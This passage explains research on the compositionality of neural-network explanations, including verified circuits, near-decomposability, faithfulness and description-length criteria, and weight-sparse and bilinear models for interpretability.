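Hadad and colleagues tried to find circuits that provably match the full network's output, within a set tolerance, for every input in a small region around a chosen image. Researchers usually test a circuit by comparing it with the full network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead placed a copy of the circuit beside the network, fed both the same input, and used a verifier, the kind of proof software that Ladner and Althoff applied to GPT-2, to check that the two outputs stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. Starting from the whole network, they removed one part at a time and kept each removal only if the proof still succeeded.

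They compared the result with that of the same procedure using samples instead of proofs. The parts were single neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) in the other three networks. The table gives averages.

| Images | Parts in sampled circuit | Parts in proved circuit | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time per proved circuit |
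|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits all held throughout the region, by construction, and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. In every network, more than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, although they had passed their tests. Proving a circuit took longer than sampling, which took less than half a second per circuit, so greater certainty required more computing, as it does with compact proofs.

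A second kind of guarantee concerns the values that replace those of the removed parts. Of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with zero or mean ablation, only 33% to 63%, depending on the network and the method, held when the removed parts took other values that they could have on nearby inputs. Here too, the verifier could find circuits of similar size that always held.

Removing parts one at a time can stop too early, as with $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ in the XOR network. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network lacks this property because $v_1$ is faithful alone but becomes unfaithful when $v_2$ is added. The property holds if the proof that a circuit is faithful covers a wide enough range of values for the removed parts, including mixtures of values from different inputs. It resembles the condition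 that Bushnaq and colleagues need for merging explanations.

To check how close their circuits were to the smallest possible, they looked for small sets of parts whose removal always breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each such set, which gives a lower limit on its size. Some of their circuits matched this limit, so no smaller faithful circuit exists. Calculating the limit is an NP-complete problem, but a standard solver solved it at this scale, which supports the objection about worst cases.

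The scale is small, however. The networks are image classifiers that researchers use to compare verifiers, and average circuit sizes ranged from about 5 to 66 neurons or filters. The guarantees cover only small regions around chosen images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The proofs also cover only a circuit's outputs, so someone would still have to work out what the 19 filters in a typical CIFAR-10 circuit do.

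## Conditions under which decomposition and composition both hold

Some descriptions of parts compose into a description of the whole. The masses of two objects determine the mass of the pair, and an account of edge and line detectors was enough to rebuild InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand. Puca and colleagues call a description strong when decomposition and composition both hold, but this definition doesn't specify what a system or its explanation must be like for both to hold. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several conditions. Some are far too strict for a neural network, and at least one is so weak that the network's raw weights satisfy it.

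### Mere aggregates

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave four criteria that a property of a whole must meet to be just an aggregate of properties of its parts.

| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts changes nothing | The sum of what the heads in one layer write | The output of a doubler and a cap joined in series |
| Adding or removing a part changes only the amount | The mass of a pile of bricks | Whether a set of constraints can all hold |
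| Dividing the whole differently gives the same total | The mass of a cake, however you slice it | The damage from removing groups of heads |
| The parts neither help nor hinder one another | The combined mass of water and alcohol | Their combined volume, which is less than the sum |

The cap in the first row limits a number to 5. If the input is 3, doubling and then capping gives 5, but capping and then doubling gives 6. The earlier story of the three boxes is an example for the second row, since any two of its constraints can hold but not all three.

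The third row describes the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, where the total damage depends on whether you add it up head by head or group by group. These heads also fail the fourth criterion, which amounts to requiring zero interaction.

Very few properties pass all four tests. Wimsatt calls the rest emergent, by which he means that they depend on how the parts are organised, not that they defy explanation. In the doubler and cap example, anyone who knows which comes first can work out the output. Being an aggregate is therefore more than composition requires, but it still doesn't guarantee decomposition.

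Wimsatt adds that whether a property is an aggregate can depend on how the system is divided into parts. In neural networks, a different choice of parts can sometimes remove an interaction, as with the bilinear layers described below.

### Weak coupling between blocks

Herbert Simon's near-decomposability is a more realistic condition. It allows parts to interact strongly within blocks but only weakly between them. Each block then behaves almost independently over short times, and over long times the blocks affect one another only through a few overall quantities, such as averages.

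Heat flow in a building is a good illustration. Suppose room A contains cubicles 1 and 2, and room B contains cubicles 3 and 4. Heat passes easily between cubicles in the same room and slowly between rooms, so the temperature of the first cubicle changes at the rate

$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = (T_2 - T_1) + \varepsilon\,(T_3 - T_1) + \varepsilon\,(T_4 - T_1),$$

and the other three follow the same pattern. Adding and subtracting these equations shows that the difference between two cubicles in one room shrinks in proportion to $e^{-(2+2\varepsilon)t}$, while the difference between the two rooms' averages shrinks in proportion to $e^{-4\varepsilon t}$.

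Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.001, with time in minutes, and start the cubicles at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. Someone who studied each room separately would predict that room A settles at 25 degrees and room B at 5. After five minutes this is nearly right, since the rooms are at 24.8 and 5.2. After 1,000 minutes they are at 15.2 and 14.8, and both predictions are off by almost ten degrees. But you can predict the slow drift from the two room averages alone.

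If heat passed between the rooms as easily as within them ($\varepsilon = 1$), both differences would shrink at the same rate, so there would be no period in which the rooms could be studied separately.

The indirect object circuit and the rest of GPT-2 small do not form a nearly decomposable system, because the circuit's interaction with the other heads is more than half as large as its own effect on the task. Even where coupling is weak, a test on short inputs may not reveal its effects. In a single forward pass, small influences can build up only over a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes a long text keeps feeding its own output back in, so they can continue to build up.

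### Structure, meaning and explanation must agree

Unlike Wimsatt and Simon, whose conditions concern the system, Gauderis and colleagues set conditions on the explanation. They start from a diagram of boxes and wires that shows the network's structure. Each box $f$ has a meaning $[\![f]\!]$, the function it computes. An explanation translates the boxes into terms a person understands.

A researcher can explain a box by its place in the diagram ($I_S$) or by studying the function it computes ($I_C$). Gauderis and colleagues require that both give the same result:

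$$I_S(f) = I_C\big([\![f]\!]\big).$$

Two boxes with the same function must therefore have the same explanation, wherever they are. On the 6502 chip, a transistor can be explained as something that "lets current through when its gate is on", but not as a "Donkey Kong transistor", because that label would not apply to an identical transistor elsewhere. The explanation of a part's use has to come from the wiring.

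A small decision tree fully satisfies this condition because each branch applies a test that anyone can read. For a large network, Gauderis and colleagues expect only partial explanations, which leave some boxes unlabeled.

### Each explanation must be enough to rebuild its part

Agreement by itself is too easy to achieve, since "a mathematical function" is a consistent and correct explanation of every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a condition they call compositional faithfulness. Someone who has only the explanation of a box must be able to reconstruct what the box computes. If $I_C^*$ is the procedure for reconstructing a function from its explanation, and $d$ measures the distance between two functions, then every box must satisfy

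$$d\big([\![f]\!],\; I_C^*(I_S(f))\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The description "doubles its input" meets this condition for a box that doubles, but "makes its input larger" does not, because it also fits a box that triples. "Copies the name it attends to" probably fails too, because it doesn't specify how strongly the attention head writes or what it does when there is no name.

According to Gauderis and colleagues, reconstructing every part "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is true if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is zero, because the reconstructed functions can then replace the originals. For any larger tolerance, recovery also requires a limit on how errors grow from part to part.

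The choice of inputs also matters. Gauderis and colleagues allow $d$ to cover only naturally occurring data. But a reconstructed part receives slightly wrong inputs from other reconstructed parts, and transcoders trained only on a model's own activations did very badly on such inputs.

### Among faithful explanations, the shortest wins

Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. Following the principle of minimum description length, they measure an explanation's length by the number of bits needed to communicate it. They use this criterion to exclude a printout of every weight, which would let anyone reconstruct every part perfectly.

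Nobody can count the bits in a person's understanding, so they use an upper limit instead. For a diagram $D$,

$$L(\text{explanation}) \;\le\; L(D) + \sum_f L\big([\![f]\!]\big) + L^{\text{int}}.$$

The first term measures how hard it is to describe the wiring, and the second measures how hard it is to describe what each box computes. The last term measures how hard it is to translate those functions into human terms.

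In their worked example, they count the bits for the toy network that names an animal and its colour, here a linear model with 64 input features, two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. The simplest diagram represents the model as one matrix. In the second, a box compresses 32 of the features into four numbers, which both an animal box and a colour box read. The third diagram removes the wire from those four numbers to the colour box, which then reads only the other 32 features.

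| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 (48 bits) | 256 (2,048 bits) | 2,096 bits |
| Entangled | 10 (160 bits) | 208 (1,664 bits) | 1,824 bits |
| Separated | 9 (144 bits) | 200 (1,600 bits) | 1,744 bits |

Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bits assigned to each box and wire is arbitrary. Cutting the wire saves bits whatever values are chosen, because it removes both a wire and eight weights, but it leaves the function unchanged only if the colour box already made no use of the four numbers. The advantage over a single matrix does depend on the values. If boxes and wires take 55 bits each, one matrix would be shorter than the entangled diagram, and at 75 bits it would be shorter than the separated one too.

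A bigger problem is that 1,744 bits is not the minimum. Since the model is linear, multiplying the compressing box by the animal box gives one matrix of 64 weights. That leaves two boxes, five wires and 128 weights, for a total of 1,136 bits. The shorter description still correctly describes what the model does, but it is a worse account of how, because it omits the four numbers that the original model computes along the way. This can happen because a new diagram only has to preserve the function of the whole.

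Cross-layer transcoders, which are already in use, have the same weakness. Their features can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes tests on a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that matched the model's behaviour but not its internal computation.

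It is also not yet possible to measure how hard a diagram's boxes are to translate into human terms. A shorter diagram is a better explanation only if the bits it saves outweigh any extra difficulty in understanding its boxes. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the code assigns shorter descriptions to models that are easier to understand, but this is close to true by definition, and nobody has such a code. They hope that compression will tend to find readable parts anyway, because the regularities a successful model exploits are often ones that people recognise. Their formal results do not depend on this being true.

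### A sparse decomposition always exists

Breaking a network into ever simpler boxes could make the diagram unmanageably large. Gauderis and colleagues argue that this need not happen, citing a theorem from Danhofer and colleagues which implies that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is compositionally sparse. A compositionally sparse function can be built from a polynomial number of smaller functions, each of which depends on a small, fixed number of variables.

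A circuit of 99 two-input XOR gates can compute whether an odd number of 100 yes-or-no inputs are on, even though the answer depends on every input. But there are so many functions of 100 yes-or-no inputs that nearly all of them would need about $10^{28}$ gates.

The theorem holds because an efficient program takes a polynomial number of elementary steps, each involving only a few bits, and listing those steps gives a sparse decomposition. For GPT-2 small, one such list is the model's own arithmetic, with more than 100 million multiplications per token. The theorem is therefore no answer to the transistor argument, since a complete list of transistors would also satisfy it. It doesn't provide a way to find a shorter decomposition, and the hardness results for circuit discovery suggest that finding the shortest would often be infeasible. It also doesn't imply that anyone could read the result,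 since a diagram of polynomial size can still have billions of boxes.

### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can train a network to have a sparse decomposition instead of searching for one afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few input and output connections.

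They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons, or single channels that carry information into or out of a layer) that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

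The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which type it is. An attention head in a later layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the network in total, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

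A second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The simplified diagram has seven nodes and four connections.

This explanation led the researchers to predict that, if the head takes an average, a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did close long nested lists with only one bracket, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the model to close a flat list with two brackets. These are successes for composition, because the researchers derived new facts about the whole network from descriptions of its parts. But the diagram leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 connections.

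Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues took about a day to interpret each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still describe scaling past this point as a challenge. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues don't expect to reach the frontier this way.

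They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind of quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

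### When the small circuit is the wrong one

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with short stories instead of code. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third.

Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which "is" must follow sentences about men and "when" must follow sentences about women. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for a real task with "he" and "she". The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning assembled a circuit for it from parts that do other things.

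Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. Drori pruned the same model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. Many of them relied on this shortcut and almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model didn't rely on it and was right on 81% of such sentences.

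Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Part of the problem may be that Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed around 100 nodes even for the simplest task. A commenter on Drori's post recommends removing random or adversarially chosen subsets instead of everything at once. Bushnaq and colleagues built this test into their decomposition.

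Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed in a large body of text, and had a language model describe those places with a short program. A description passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text while covering no more than half of the text.

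In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero MLP weights reliably passed, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in a dense version of Drori's model, and 0.4% in the dense Pythia-70M. Sparse training evidently helps a lot, but even in the best case about 85% of the nonzero weights have no short description of this kind. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does, so they can't be used to reconstruct the model.

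### Sparse activations and sparse factors

Researchers can also limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output at any token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy whether the neuron would be active, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. But the dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons per layer.

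Korznikov and colleagues found that a circuit of 11 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability a language model gave to "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They tried 15 more prompts, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit explains a single prediction, so combining the circuits remains a separate problem.

The true parts of this model are known, so researchers can also use it to test other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one MLP and gave it the correct numbers of total and active features. The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with only about 1% error, but the directions its features wrote had an average similarity of 0.71 to those of the real neurons, where 1 is a perfect match. An SAE reached 0.47. The transcoder thus failed to recover the MLP's true parts, even though the method's assumptions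 held for this model.

Dense models can be made sparse after training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix by a product of two sparse ones, so each unit between the two connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. They applied this to individual matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder features, and fitting the matrices took less than 1% as much data as fitting the transcoders.

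Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder. The errors accumulated, and the loss reached 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero weights brought it down to 3.44. A model of the same sparsity that Yan and colleagues had trained from scratch reached 3.45, using about 140 times as much text. But they made the adjustment by training the weights to predict text, not to imitate GPT-2, so the result may be a sparse model of similar ability that works differently from the one they set out to explain.

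### Layers that multiply instead of switching

Much of the difficulty in composing layers comes from nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which interrupt the algebra. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced them with multiplication. A bilinear layer applies two matrices to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry. Any chosen output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which one can write as $x^{\top} Q x$ for a symmetric matrix $Q$. Standard linear algebra turns this into

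$$x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of $Q$) and the $\lambda_i$ are their weights.

The simplest case is an output equal to $x_1 x_2$. The two inputs interact as strongly as they can, since neither has any effect when the other is zero. But the same output is also

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

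If we take the sum and difference of the inputs as the parts, their interaction is zero. This is Wimsatt's point about choosing a division. But another output of the same layer may need different directions, so there may be no single set of parts that removes the interactions from every output.

Pearce and colleagues found that a few directions often account for most of the effect. In a six-layer language model, one feature promotes words such as "good" when "not" appears alongside negative words. Two directions out of hundreds approximated when this feature is active reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.66. The patterns were similar in models with 12 and 16 layers. Bilinear models matched the loss of ordinary ones when given the same training time and did slightly worse when given the same data, so the penalty is tiny compared with that of weight sparsity. However, the analysis covers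 one MLP at a time and, in the language models, relied on SAEs to decide which outputs to explain.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) extends the idea to several layers. Stacking bilinear layers gives a polynomial, which the paper represents as a tensor network, a set of multidimensional arrays joined along shared dimensions. The method ranks the directions at each layer by how much they matter to the whole network, then discards the least important.

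They tested it on a three-layer model that reads house numbers in photographs. Discarding about 70% of the directions did not reduce its accuracy. Such models with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks.

Analysing each layer by itself would have made the model look more complex than it is. That analysis suggested that between 83 and 229 directions mattered at each layer, but only 2 to 13 did when judged by their effect on the whole network.

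The method also comes with the kind of error bound that the definition of compositional faithfulness lacks. To keep the relative error of an $L$-layer network below $\epsilon$, it is enough that each cut discards no more than a share

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2^{L+1} - 1}$$

of the squared size of the matrix that ranks the directions at that stage. For an error of 5%, this is one part in 6,000 with three layers and about one part in 3.3 million with twelve. The bound applies to the network's coefficients, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on its loss to future work.

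None of this covers ordinary transformers, whose attention and normalisation are not polynomials. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, a method that does represent an entire transformer as one tensor. The tensor changes with the input, so each one applies to only one text. It has an entry for every pairing of a number in the input vectors with a number in the output vectors. For GPT-2 small and a text of 1,024 tokens, that is about 600 billion entries.
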